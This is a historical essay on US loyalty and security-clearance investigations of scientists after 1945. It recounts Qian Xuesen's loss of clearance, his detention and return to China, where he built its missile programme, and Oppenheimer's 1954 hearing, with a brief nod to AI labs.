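# Loyalty investigations and the loss of scientists, from Qian Xuesen and Oppenheimer to AI labs

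## How did the United States investigate scientists' loyalty after 1945?

In the decade after the Second World War, the United States government examined the politics, friendships and private habits of the people who did its secret work, including scientists. It did this through the security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information and which an agency gives only after investigating the person. A loyalty investigation is an inquiry into someone's politics, associations and allegiance, and it can be completed without proof that the person has done anything. Officials could also conclude that someone was a security risk, meaning unsafe to trust with secrets, while thinking the person entirely loyal.

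The best-remembered cases from the period are those of Qian Xuesen and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Qian, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, lost his clearance and eventually went to China, where he led the missile programme. Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, lost his clearance in 1954 and stayed in the United States. Most of the other people affected by loyalty investigations never became famous, but any estimate of how much American science lost has to include them. The same questions about loyalty now arise at the companies that train the most capable AI models, because their researchers also know things that rival states would like to learn.

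### Who needed a clearance

Atomic work came under a separate law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It barred people from "restricted data" until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb project, had decided that their access would not endanger the country. Restricted data meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except data the Commission judged safe to publish. A chemist working on fuel for a power reactor could therefore need a clearance, just as a bomb designer did.

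The rule also covered employees of the companies and universities that the Commission hired to run its plants and laboratories. Every contractor had to promise in writing to keep uncleared people away from restricted data. *Classification 116*, the National Archives' guide to the FBI's files on these cases, reports that the Bureau also agreed in 1947 to investigate whole companies and their top officers when the Commission asked. By 1951 the FBI had so many cases that it was lobbying for a change in the law. In 1952 Congress moved many of them to the Civil Service Commission, the government's personnel agency. The FBI kept the cases involving sensitive posts and any case in which evidence of disloyalty turned up.

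The Atomic Energy Commission (1951) told Congress in its ninth semiannual report that about 200,000 people had been investigated from January 1947 to the end of 1950. It examined about 2,300 of them further. About 700 of these were cleared, and the remaining 1,600 resigned, left before a decision or were refused clearance. Nearly 99% of those investigated therefore passed at the first attempt, while about 70% of those examined further were never cleared. The figures cover the whole workforce, not just scientists, and the 1,600 include both people the Commission judged unsafe and people who may have left for another job.

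Firms with military contracts came under a separate system, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) gives an unusually full account of how it affected one engineer. William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation in 1937 as a junior engineer and draftsman and rose to general manager. He was credited with a flight simulator and a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. The company had agreed to exclude from its classified work anyone the armed services named, though the agreement did not require it to dismiss them. The Secretary of the Navy named Greene in April 1953. Greene had not been convicted of anything, but the company discharged him because it had no work he could do without access to classified information. He could not find another job as an aeronautical engineer, and the Court considered the field closed to him for all practical purposes.

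Scientists in ordinary federal laboratories came under a third programme, the general one for civil servants. It affected more than two million employees, according to the reference entry *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. A professor who took no secret contract or federal job could stay outside these programmes.

### A case, step by step

Under *Executive Order 9835*, which President Truman signed on March 21, 1947, investigators began by checking an applicant's name against the files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission, military intelligence and the House Committee on Un-American Activities. They also checked with local police, schools, former employers and referees. Unfavourable information about loyalty led to a "full field investigation", a much deeper inquiry into the person's life. A central index listed everyone whom any department had investigated for loyalty since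 September 1939, so one agency could find out about another's earlier inquiry. For atomic work, the FBI investigated applicants and reported its findings, but the Atomic Energy Commission decided whether to clear them.

Under the Commission's rules of September 1950, if the report raised a doubt about an employee, the local manager first decided whether that person would keep working during the case. (In the civil service, Truman's order let a department head suspend anyone at any time.) The manager then delivered a notification letter in person, which stated the charges and described the damaging information in only as much detail as security allowed. The employee had ten days to answer in writing and say that he would attend a hearing. If he missed the deadline, he lost the hearing and the Commission decided the case on the existing file.

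A board of three heard the case in private. Where practicable, one member knew the person's field of work. The accused could challenge a member for bias, bring a lawyer, call witnesses and testify. If he stayed silent, the board could hold that against him. Under the rules, members were to avoid the attitude of a prosecutor and treat the proceeding as "an inquiry and not a trial". This informality also put the accused at a disadvantage, because the board admitted hearsay and read FBI reports that neither he nor his lawyer could see. The board could ask for an informant to come and face questions, but according to the rules, "confrontation may not be possible" when sources were confidential.

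The burden of proof also differed from a court's. The members had to recommend refusal unless they could positively find that a clearance would not endanger national security. Their recommendation went to the local manager, who also gathered information on what the atomic programme would lose without the person under investigation. The manager did not share this information with that person. A person facing refusal could ask a central review board to examine the record, and the Commission's General Manager made the final decision. Only people already in the programme could appeal until September 1950, when new rules gave job applicants the same right.

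Greene's first hearing, in January 1952, shows how little of the evidence an accused person might see. A military board had revoked his clearances the month before, although the services had cleared him three times since August 1949. The letter accused him of associating with Communists between 1943 and 1947, visiting the Soviet embassy and attending the dinner of an alleged front organisation. He replied that the suspect friends were his former wife's and that he had gone to embassies to sell the company's products. Company executives and military officers vouched for him. The government called no witnesses. The Supreme Court thought it obvious from the board's questions that the board was relying on confidential reports, and evident that its members had never met the informants or questioned the investigators who had interviewed them.

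The civil service rules permitted much the same thing. An investigating agency could withhold an informant's name even from the department judging the case, as long as it described the source well enough for the department to weigh the information. This secrecy protected informants inside the Communist Party, who were useful only while nobody knew who they were. But it also covered every other confidential source, including a neighbour with a grudge. An accused person who did not know who had spoken against him could not show that the speaker had a motive to lie.

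Greene won at that hearing, but fifteen months later the Navy barred him again, this time without a hearing. By 1954 the charges included that the *Daily Worker* and *Das Kapital* had been in his former marital home. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959, six years after he had lost his job, on the limited ground that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised the armed services to take away a man's job without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers.

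### From disloyalty to "security risk"

Official suspicion of Communists in government predated the Cold War. *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) traces the modern programmes to the Hatch Act of 1939, which barred from federal jobs anyone in an organisation that advocated overthrowing the constitutional form of government. A wartime review of several thousand complaints led to 36 dismissals, a result that the officials in charge described in 1942 as out of all proportion to the effort. Congress kept pressing, and the encyclopedia entry *Loyalty-Security Programs* presents Truman's 1947 order as an attempt to forestall harsher measures from Congress.

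Under Truman's loyalty test, a department could refuse to hire someone or remove them only if it had "reasonable grounds" to believe they were disloyal. Most of the evidence that counted was serious: espionage, treason, advocacy of revolution, deliberate leaks, or service to another government. The loosest criterion was membership of, or even "sympathetic association" with, any group on the Attorney General's list of subversive organisations.

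Loyalty investigations were therefore under way before the events that people now associate with them. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and *The Red Scare* (Atomic Archive) dates the wider panic from about that time. Early in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviets. The Korean War began in June. That August Congress gave the heads of eleven agencies, and of any others the President might add, the power to suspend employees summarily and dismiss them without outside review when national security seemed to require it. In April 1951 Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (1951) changed the civil service test to "reasonable doubt" as to a person's loyalty. A board that could not decide whether an employee was loyal could now remove him, whereas the old wording had required it to keep him.

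The same events made scientists more valuable, and the government was trying to hire them while it tightened its screening. Truman had told the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1950 to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In July he asked Congress for an extra $260 million for the Commission's plants, and in December for another $1.05 billion. In its personnel policy that autumn, the Commission warned that manpower was growing scarce.

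President Eisenhower replaced Truman's programme on April 27, 1953. The White House's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) required each department head to ensure that employing a person was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Besides disloyalty, investigators now looked for unreliability, heavy drinking, drug addiction, what the order called "sexual perversion", a legal finding of insanity, treatment for a serious mental or neurological disorder without satisfactory evidence of a cure, false statements, and any circumstance that might expose a person to pressure. A loyal employee whom a foreign service might blackmail could fail this test. Some scientists cautiously welcomed the change, because the loyalty criteria had proved unwieldy and the new ones did not require anyone to brand a colleague disloyal. But the new criteria covered much more of a person's life. Departments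 also had to reassess people who had undergone a full field investigation under Truman, even if they had been cleared, wherever the earlier standard had been weaker. The order closed the central Loyalty Review Board to new appeals.

Eisenhower's order of 1953 was less of a change for atomic scientists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had required investigation of character and associations from the start, and the Atomic Energy Commission's criteria of November 1950 already listed alcoholism, mental illness and homosexuality. Several criteria also applied to a person's husband or wife. Others covered frequent visits to a friend with "subversive interests", and close relatives living in a hostile country if the person's own views seemed sympathetic to it. Wulf observes that the Commission largely set its own security policy and in some respects set an example for other agencies. On this view,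 Eisenhower's order extended to the whole civil service a kind of judgment that atomic workers already faced. When the Commission ruled against Oppenheimer in 1954, its majority stressed that disloyalty was only one basis for disqualification, along with defects of character and dangerous associations.

### Four ways to lose a scientist

A country can lose a scientist in four ways:

- He goes to a rival state, as Qian did.
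- He goes to a third country, whether an ally or a neutral.
- He stays but leaves secret work, by dismissal or by choice. Greene and Oppenheimer both belong here, and the country may still have the benefit of such a person's teaching and published research.
- He never joins. He applies and fails the vetting (the check on his background, contacts and conduct), or he does not apply at all.

Departure for a rival state is the rarest kind of loss because it requires several conditions at once. The rival must want the scientist and be able to use him, and he needs a tie of birth, family or conviction strong enough to take him there. He also needs a way out, which a government worried about its secrets has strong reason to block; the United States held Qian for five years before letting him go. Few American scientists met these conditions. The cases that do occur are a poor guide to the total loss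 because they are easy to remember, each with a name, a date of departure and sometimes a weapons programme that followed.

When a scientist moves to a third country, a university appointment or passport file usually records it, though the motives may be mixed. Personnel records document exits from secret work, but they were hard to interpret even at the time. In December 1950 the Federation of American Scientists reported that a Dr Meyerhoff had protested against an official's suggestion that scientists stood out among the loyalty cases. Meyerhoff challenged the official to show where there were more scientists among them, proportionately or otherwise. The Commission's published totals could not have settled the argument, because they did not separate scientists from everyone else.

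The people who stayed away are the hardest to count because, unlike failed applicants, they left no file. A chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful work or contacts because they fear being investigated, would show among them, but they did not have to tell anyone why they turned a job down, and they may have had several reasons. Suffolk University's *Prof. Kirtley F. Mather, February 19, 1950* records a remark from that month that the Atomic Energy Commission was finding it extremely difficult to mobilise scientists for the hydrogen bomb. The reasons given were that some scientists had informally vowed to do no research whose basic purpose was destruction, and that some who had worked on the atomic bomb for fear of a German one felt no such compulsion about Russia. Vetting may have kept others away in the same months, but the shortage of recruits alone does not show how many. The individual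 case histories that the Federation compiled, which a symposium paper, *Science and Security*, describes, do not show this either, because they cover people who came up against the security rules and leave out anyone who took a university post instead and never filled in the form.

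## Why was Qian Xuesen pushed out, and what did China gain from him?

Qian Xuesen, spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in American records of the time, left China in 1935 on a scholarship to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1936 he moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study under the Hungarian-born aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán. He soon joined a small group of students nicknamed the "Suicide Squad" for their dangerous rocket experiments. According to *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a profile from Caltech's aeronautical laboratories (GALCIT), he received his doctorate in 1939. In 1943 he and two colleagues drafted the first document to use the name "Jet Propulsion Laboratory".

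The armed forces began paying for this research. Qian worked on rockets that helped heavy aircraft take off, and he received a security clearance even though he was a Chinese citizen, since China was a wartime ally. In 1945 von Kármán put him on the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Group and took him to Germany, where he inspected wind tunnels and questioned Wernher von Braun, the leading figure in German rocketry. *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, a chapter of von Kármán's memoirs, describes these years. Von Kármán was Qian's friend and believed him innocent, so his account is biased, but he knew many of the people involved in the case. He remembered that Qian proposed, half as a joke, a separate armed service for guided missiles, because they needed different skills from other weapons.

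Qian visited China in 1947 and married Jiang Ying, whose father had been a military adviser to the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek. Von Kármán later heard that Qian had turned down the presidency of his old university in Shanghai during the visit. He went back to MIT and became a permanent resident of the United States. In 1949 Caltech made him a professor and head of its new jet propulsion centre, and he applied for American citizenship.

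### How he lost his clearance

On June 6, 1950, two FBI agents came to Qian's office and asked whether he was a Communist. *Qian Xuesen*, Qi's article for a community history of Chinese Americans, gives the most detailed chronology of what followed, though other sources differ on some details. It traces the investigation to a technical article by Homer Joe Stewart, a Caltech researcher, which the government had intercepted in Paris. The FBI could not tell who had leaked the article, and it first pursued Sidney Weinbaum, a research chemist at Caltech.

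Qian belonged to Weinbaum's social circle in Pasadena in the late 1930s. He often went to the Weinbaums' house to listen to classical music, and he had recommended Weinbaum for a job. The circle also included Frank Malina, of the rocket group, and Frank Oppenheimer, J. Robert Oppenheimer's younger brother. The FBI believed that a gathering Qian had attended was a meeting of the local Communist Party, and that he was on the party's 1938 membership list under the name "John Decker". Qian denied that he had ever been a Communist. He told the agents that he thought his friends were loyal, and he would not speculate about their politics.

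The military services then withdrew his clearance. Von Kármán dates this to July, but Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *The Cox Committee and the Tsien Case* (1999) gives June. June fits better, because by June 19 Qian was already explaining to the FBI why he intended to resign and leave. Von Kármán had heard that Qian attracted suspicion by refusing to testify against Weinbaum, who was tried for perjury and sentenced to four years in prison. But Weinbaum was arrested only on June 16, so if Qian lost his clearance in early June, a refusal at the trial came too late to be the cause. Von Kármán allowed that the FBI's interest might have begun earlier. The likelier grounds are the old friendships, the membership list and Qian's refusal to denounce anyone when the agents first asked.

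Qian told Caltech's president, Lee DuBridge, that he could not do research in jet propulsion without a clearance. He said he would rather return to his family in China than stay in the United States under suspicion. DuBridge advised him to appeal, but Qian and many of his friends doubted that a Chinese citizen could win in the atmosphere of that summer. Qian also resented having to prove that he was not a Communist.

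### The journey that Kimball stopped

Qian arranged to fly from Canada to Hong Kong at the end of August and packed his books and notes for shipment. He also went to Washington to argue his case. There he met Dan Kimball, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who was ultimately responsible for some of Qian's projects. Qian told Kimball he would go to China unless he got his clearance back. When nothing happened, he telephoned Kimball to say he was leaving.

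Kimball alerted the Immigration Service. He later told von Kármán that he had feared the Chinese Communists would extract what Qian knew about secret American work on jet propulsion, and that he had not wanted the country to lose a valuable scientist. Von Kármán suspected that Kimball also feared trouble with the Navy and Congress if Qian reached China and it came out that the Under Secretary had known of his plans. Kimball seems to have expected Qian to be detained briefly and then win an appeal, since by Kimball's own account there was not the slightest evidence against him.

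Federal agents seized the luggage on August 25. When Qian tried to leave three days later, an immigration officer stopped him. Newspapers reported that the government had captured secret data on its way to China. On September 7 agents arrested him at home in front of his wife and two small children and took him to a detention centre on Terminal Island, in the port of Los Angeles. He spent fourteen days there according to von Kármán, or eleven going by Qi's dates. Qian later recalled that he could not speak to anyone, that guards switched on the light every fifteen minutes all night, and that he lost 30 pounds.

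### Ordered out and forbidden to leave

In October 1950 the Immigration Service opened deportation proceedings under the McCarran Act, which Congress had just passed against Communist organisations and their members. When he returned from China in 1947, Qian had answered "no" to an immigration form's question about membership of any organisation that advocated overthrowing the government by force. If he had been a Communist in 1938, that answer was false and his re-entry was illegal.

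The officials also asked Qian whether he would fight for the United States against Communist China. He thought for a long time before replying, "My essential allegiance is to the people of China." He added that he would fight on the American side if its aim was the good of the Chinese people, as he expected it would be. This was a careful answer to a hypothetical question, but a poor one for a man trying to keep access to American secrets. Chinese troops entered the Korean War against American forces that autumn.

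The evidence that Qian was a party member was thin. Two former Los Angeles policemen testified that they had seen his name on cards they said identified party members. Von Kármán's colleague Frank Marble told him that the handwriting was not Qian's. Marble also described a Communist professor who at first refused to testify because he said the charges were untrue. Prosecutors then indicted the professor on a four-year-old perjury charge, and he testified against Qian, but said only that he "assumed" Qian was a member because he had seen him at alleged party meetings. The professor was probably Richard Lewis, a chemist at the University of Delaware, who according to Qi later attributed his statements to heavy pressure from immigration officials. The Service ordered Qian's deportation on April 26, 1951.

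But the government would not let him go. U. Alexis Johnson, the American ambassador at the later talks with China, explained in *Despatch 2 from Geneva* that foreigners did not need a permit to leave the United States, so the government had to issue a restraining order against each person it wanted to keep in the country. It issued these orders against many Chinese with technical training. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy put the number at about 150, while Xia (2021), in *Negotiating the Return of Civilians*, counted roughly 175 scientists and students.

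The deportation order and the restraining order served different purposes. Immigration officials had to decide whether a foreigner had been a Communist, regardless of how much he knew about rockets. The defence authorities were concerned with what he knew, and they especially did not want to send China a suspected Communist who had done years of secret work. Qi attributes the ban on leaving to the Justice Department, but that department included the Immigration Service, which was also tracking the restraining orders in 1955. The two conflicting aims could therefore exist within a single department. Nobody above the officials forced a choice between them until American diplomats needed something from China.

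According to von Kármán, the United States held Qian in order to wait until everything he knew was out of date. Qian had no access to new secrets after June 1950, so each year in Pasadena left him further behind current American work. He had to stay within Los Angeles County and report to the Immigration Service once a month, but he went on teaching at Caltech. In 1954 he published *Engineering Cybernetics*, a textbook on how to keep complicated machines stable and under control. The book was openly available, including to readers in Beijing, and its subject mattered greatly to missile guidance.

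### How he was released

By the spring of 1955 the American government had decided that releasing most of the detained Chinese would be more useful diplomatically than holding them. Qi describes a memorandum of April 1 in which the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, recommended to President Eisenhower that they go free to help obtain the release of Americans held in China. A review of about 110 Chinese with sensitive technical knowledge had identified only two whom the government could not release: Qian, and an engineer named David Wang who had worked on the Nike missile. The State Department's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* records that Qian's was the only restraining order in force after March 24, and that the Immigration Service revoked it on August 3.

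In June Qian had managed to send a letter to Chen Shutong, a senior member of China's legislature, asking for help. China raised his case when Chinese and American ambassadors met in Geneva on August 1. The day before, it had released eleven convicted American airmen whom it had captured during the Korean War. On August 4 Qian received permission to leave the United States.

Several accounts, including GALCIT's profile, describe this as an exchange of Qian for the airmen. Von Kármán had heard a rumour of a swap and did not believe it. Chinese archives support a looser connection. Xia found that Beijing freed the airmen before the talks began to remove an American excuse, put pressure on Washington and prepare the ground for higher-level talks. In earlier consular talks, Chinese officials had tried hard to avoid trading convicted Americans for Chinese students. On August 7, four days after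 the American order lapsed, a cable from the Chinese Foreign Ministry (1955) still cited Qian's letter as proof that the United States made it difficult for Chinese students to leave. The ministry would have had little reason to do this if Beijing had just bargained for Qian, although the officials who wrote the cable may not yet have heard of his release.

Both governments nonetheless understood that the releases affected each other. Washington had begun releasing the Chinese with its own prisoners in mind, and the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, cited the airmen as evidence of his government's good faith, as the State Department's *Telegram 412 from Geneva* shows. Qian was the only person Wang raised by name. According to Qi, Premier Zhou Enlai later thought getting Qian back was enough to justify the talks.

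Qian sailed from Los Angeles with his family on September 17, 1955. He told reporters that he did not plan to return and had no reason to.

### Was he a spy?

The American government never charged Qian with espionage, but the accusation reappeared in 1999, when a House Select Committee under Representative Christopher Cox published a report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The Cox report presented Qian as an early example of Chinese espionage. It stated that the spying allegations made against him in the 1950s were "presumed to be true" and that he had worked on the Titan, an American intercontinental missile.

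The claim about the Titan cannot be right. Qian lost his clearance in 1950 and left the country in September 1955, and work on the Titan began that October. The Space Review's *Is a secret a lie if it just isn't true?* (2008) traced the error to a briefing that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the committee in December 1998. The agency later released six pages of charts from the briefing. They contain the claim about the Titan, possibly because a later version of the missile used propellants similar to those of China's first intercontinental missile. The committee also cited the briefing as its source for an allegation of spying. The charts contain no such allegation, but it may have been made orally. Time's *The Next Cold War* repeated the claim about the Titan and moved the loss of clearance to 1955, which made it seem possible that Qian had worked on the missile.

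The seized papers are the only physical evidence offered against Qian. The shipment weighed 1,700 or 1,800 pounds, depending on the account, and customs officials claimed in 1950 that it included classified material. Von Kármán had heard that Qian asked a colleague, Clark Millikan, to check the papers before he packed them. The U.S. Attorney examined them and cleared Qian of removing classified documents. Qi also writes that prosecutors had found no evidence of spying in the papers by November 1950. The Cox report nevertheless mentioned allegations that Qian had tried to send classified documents to China. It cited his biographer, Iris Chang, but left out her finding that the allegations were false.

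In its reply to the Cox report, the Chinese government said that Qian had taken no research materials with him and had even left behind some of his everyday belongings (text posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS 1999). This claim is about his departure in 1955, so it does not help settle what was in the boxes that the US government had seized five years earlier. Beijing also had an obvious interest in denying that its missile programme began with a theft.

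Chang asked the committee whether it had new evidence and was told that anything missing from the footnotes was probably classified and that she would have to take the committee's word for it. She told the Federation's *Secrecy & Government Bulletin* that she had not ruled out that Qian was a spy, but that she would need to see evidence and the government had not provided any. It would be hard to reach a firmer conclusion either way. The committee's errors over the Titan and the papers are a reason to distrust its private assurances too. Proof that Qian had joined the party in 1938 would show that he had lied on an immigration form, which was grounds for deporting him, but it would not show that he had spied.

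### Would he have gone anyway?

The official Chinese account is that Qian had always intended to go back to China, which would mean that losing his clearance affected only the timing. In its reply to the Cox report, Beijing said he had yearned to return since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. A Chinese biographical work, *A Chinese Painting “A Corner of the Westlake”*, finds the same intention in a landscape painting that hung in his bedroom in his later years, inscribed "Returning in another day". But a friend of his father's had painted it in 1941 and sent it to him in America, so it is better evidence of what people at home hoped for than of what Qian planned.

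His college roommate, Yuan Shaowen, insisted instead that Qian had never intended to go back, because China had no facilities for his research, and that he went because he was forced to. Yuan and Beijing each had reasons to prefer one story, so Qian's conduct before June 1950 is more useful evidence. He was in China in 1947 and, if von Kármán's information was correct, had an offer to run a university, but he chose to return to MIT. He then accepted permanent residence, moved to a better post at Caltech and applied for citizenship. Applying was an odd step for someone preparing to leave, although an aeronautical engineer who depended on military contracts had plenty of practical reasons to do it.

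Qian's plan to travel in August 1950 was serious. The Los Angeles Times' *Qian Xuesen dies at 98; rocket scientist helped establish Jet Propulsion Laboratory* reports that he described it as a visit to his ageing parents, but he had told the FBI he was leaving his job, and he was shipping most of a ton of books and notes. However, the plan came weeks after he lost his clearance, and he at first told Kimball that he would go only if he did not get it back, which suggests that restoring it in July might have kept him. He also told the FBI that he had felt welcome in America for more than ten years and no longer did, so he probably would not have left in 1950 if the government had left him alone. It is harder to judge whether he would have stayed for another twenty years, because his father was in China and the new government there wanted people like him.

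Five years of detention settled Qian's decision to leave. At first he fought the deportation order, partly, some associates thought, to clear his name. Later he stopped fighting it and worked to leave. Von Kármán thought Qian had come to believe that only China had helped him, and that Qian also felt let down by von Kármán himself, who had influential friends in Washington.

The best-known line about the case is Kimball's: "It was the stupidest thing this country ever did." He added that Qian was no more a Communist than he was, and that "we forced him to go". The Los Angeles Times credits the remark to the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, but neither its obituary nor GALCIT's profile gives a date for it. Kimball had wanted to keep Qian in the country, but his own call to the Immigration Service led to the arrest, the headlines and the deportation case, after which Qian no longer wanted to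 stay.

### What China got

When Qian reached China in October 1955, the country had no missile industry and very few people who had worked on a large rocket. In 1956 the government set up a missile research academy under the Ministry of Defence and put him in charge of it. On October 27, 1966, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Von Kármán added a footnote about the test to his chapter, concluding that in "a scant ten years" his former student had made China a potential missile power.

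That gives Qian credit for a good deal of Soviet engineering. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help, and it supplied R-2 missiles, technical documents and advisers. Soviet forces already had more advanced missiles than the R-2, a longer-range descendant of the German V-2, but it was still an enormous help to beginners. Chinese engineers could take apart a working missile, learn how to make each part, and ask the advisers about anything the drawings did not explain. Even the Cox report, which gave Qian such a large role, acknowledged that Soviet technology and knowledge had aided China's early space programme, which developed alongside its long-range missiles.

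The Soviet advisers left in 1960, when relations between the two governments broke down. That year China launched a missile it had built itself, a copy of the Soviet R-2. The South China Morning Post's *US outcast who founded missile programme* calls it the country's first home-grown missile and places it under Qian's "direct stewardship". The launch showed that Chinese factories could reproduce a Soviet weapon, which was a considerable achievement for a four-year-old organisation, but the organisation was still some way from designing a missile of its own.

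The first real test of that was the Dongfeng-2 ("East Wind 2"), a longer-range missile that Chinese engineers developed from what they had learned on the R-2. Its first flight, in 1962, failed. The engineers reviewed the design and did much more ground testing, and in 1964 the missile flew successfully. An improved version carried the nuclear warhead in 1966. Hundreds of people, some of them also trained abroad, worked on its engines, structure and guidance, and a separate programme produced the warhead. Von Kármán at first thought that rumours linking Qian to the Chinese atomic bomb were probably untrue. The footnote about 1966 does not really contradict this, since a missile expert could be responsible for the test without having designed the bomb.

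Qian's own contribution was mostly organisational. He had watched the American effort grow from a few students into a national laboratory, and he had advised the Pentagon on where the technology was heading. He could tell the Chinese government which specialists it needed, what they should work on first and how the parts of a programme fitted together. His old joke about a separate service for missiles had a serious argument behind it, and the academy of 1956 gave Chinese missile work its own organisation.

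Qian also trained the academy's first recruits, most of whom came from other branches of engineering, by giving them introductory lectures on missiles. Much of what he could offer was tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and pass on in person. The Cox committee's technical expert said that Chinese missile engineers in the 1990s might understand a problem from textbooks and still have trouble applying that understanding, and that contact with foreign engineers could help. In 1956 Qian could provide some of that help from inside China. But he was more a theorist and administrator than a production engineer, and the Chinese learned how to machine engines and manufacture guidance systems largely from Soviet advisers and from their own failures.

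His reputation with the leadership was probably as important as his lectures. Mao Zedong and other leaders welcomed him as the man who could quickly improve China's weapons, and he later joined the party's Central Committee. Missiles had to compete with everything else a poor country needed, and the leaders could not judge the engineering themselves. When a former head of jet propulsion at Caltech told them that China could build missiles, they had a reason to believe him and keep paying after a failure like the one in 1962. His years under arrest and suspicion in America can only have helped, since they made it hard for anyone in Beijing to portray him as an American sympathiser.

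Accounts differ on how long Qian's influence lasted. The Los Angeles Times obituary credits him with leading China to intercontinental missiles, anti-ship missiles, satellites and the launch of an astronaut in 2003, when he was 91. The Space Review, which is sympathetic to Qian, says he had probably stopped contributing to the programme by the 1970s or earlier. The South China Morning Post credits the later achievements to a system he helped set up, which is an easier claim to defend.

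None of these writers estimates how many years Qian saved China, and the number can't be worked out from the dates. China would almost certainly have built missiles without him. The Soviet Union made its 1957 agreement with the Chinese government, and would probably have sent the R-2s whoever was running the academy. Qian is more likely to have made a difference in two periods: at the start, when he helped persuade the leadership to begin in 1956 and gave the work a structure, and after 1960, when the Soviet advisers had gone and the engineers had to decide for themselves what to do next. It seems plausible that he saved China a few years, but crediting him with the whole decade leaves out both the Soviet missiles and the Chinese engineers.

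Qian's knowledge was still useful to China in 1955, although the United States had delayed his departure to make it obsolete. He was well behind current American work, but China was a beginner, and the first missile it learned to build was developed from the V-2, whose designers he had questioned in Germany in 1945. His experience of running a research programme had not gone out of date. The delay may not have set China back much. In 1950 the country was just out of a civil war and about to fight in Korea, and it had no missile programme for him to join. When he arrived in 1955, the government was ready to start one.

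## Did the Oppenheimer hearing make scientists unwilling to work for the government?

After he lost his clearance, Oppenheimer stayed in Princeton, where he directed the Institute for Advanced Study, until his death in 1967. The Soviet Union therefore gained nothing from his case comparable to what China gained from Qian's. The United States lost his advice, and any wider harm would have come through other scientists trusting the government less, leaving its laboratories or refusing to join them. There is plenty of evidence that the hearing angered scientists and damaged morale, but much weaker evidence that it drove many of them out of government work.

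### The charges and the verdict

From 1947 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the eight members present unanimously advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. This weapon gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. Truman decided to go ahead three months later. One of the main questions in Oppenheimer's case was whether he continued to discourage people from working on the weapon after that decision.

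On November 7, 1953, William Borden, who until June had been executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the director of the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. According to *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Campbell* (Campbell, 1954), written by one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the FBI circulated the letter on November 30 with a summary of its file on Oppenheimer. The Commission voted to open a case on December 10, and on December 23 it told Oppenheimer that it had suspended his clearance. According to *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* (Jaeggli, 2022), the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave him one evening to choose between resigning and facing a hearing. Oppenheimer replied that resigning would mean agreeing that he was unfit to serve the government.

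Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) counts 24 allegations by the Commission against Oppenheimer. Most concerned his left-wing past. He had given money to Communist causes until 1942, and his brother, his wife and a former fiancée had all been Communists. The most damaging episode dated from late 1942 or early 1943, when a friend, Haakon Chevalier, sounded him out about passing technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused. But he waited about eight months to report the approach, told an Army security officer a made-up version of it, and for months would not name Chevalier. He was still seeing Chevalier in December 1953. The last allegation was that he had obstructed work on the hydrogen bomb.

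Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired the three-member board that heard the case between April 12 and May 6, 1954. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scientists React to Board Verdict* (1954) counted 38 witnesses besides Oppenheimer and his wife. Only Borden accused him of disloyalty. Thirty witnesses thought he was not a security risk and five thought he was. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely identified with the hydrogen bomb, believed Oppenheimer was loyal but testified that he would feel safer if public matters rested in other hands.

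On May 27 all three board members found that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen, but Gray and Morgan recommended against clearing him. They thought he had seriously disregarded the security rules, was too easily influenced, and had been less than candid with the board. They also found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "sufficiently disturbing" that they doubted whether he should take part in future defence work if he brought the same attitudes to it. Evans dissented. The Commission voted 4–1 against Oppenheimer on June 28 and announced its decision the next day, one day before his consulting contract ran out.

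In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's work, vacated the decision. She said the Commission had used a flawed process that violated its own regulations.

### Why the hydrogen bomb charge caused the most alarm

Most of the protests the Federation of American Scientists collected in June 1954 dealt with the complaint that Oppenheimer had lacked "enthusiasm" for the hydrogen bomb. Few scientists had as many past Communist friends as he did, and those who had none could think the charges about associations did not affect them. But anyone who advised the government on a weapon had to say whether it would work and whether it was worth building, and a later administration might dislike the answer. If a board could then hold the advice against him, an adviser could protect himself only by guessing which opinions would stay popular.

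The council of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, made this argument on June 12. It warned that an adviser in that position "may be tempted to give advice that is politically safe rather than technically valid". The Society had worked out its position before it knew the result. Physics Today reproduces two drafts, one in case Oppenheimer won and one in case he lost, and the published statement included much of the second.

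Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research office, had already made a similar objection when he testified to the board. He said people could read the Commission's letter of charges as putting a man on trial "because he held opinions", and that the board should have refused to start until the Commission rewrote it. In June he argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that stifling opinion could wreck any effort of free men, but would wreck science faster and more completely.

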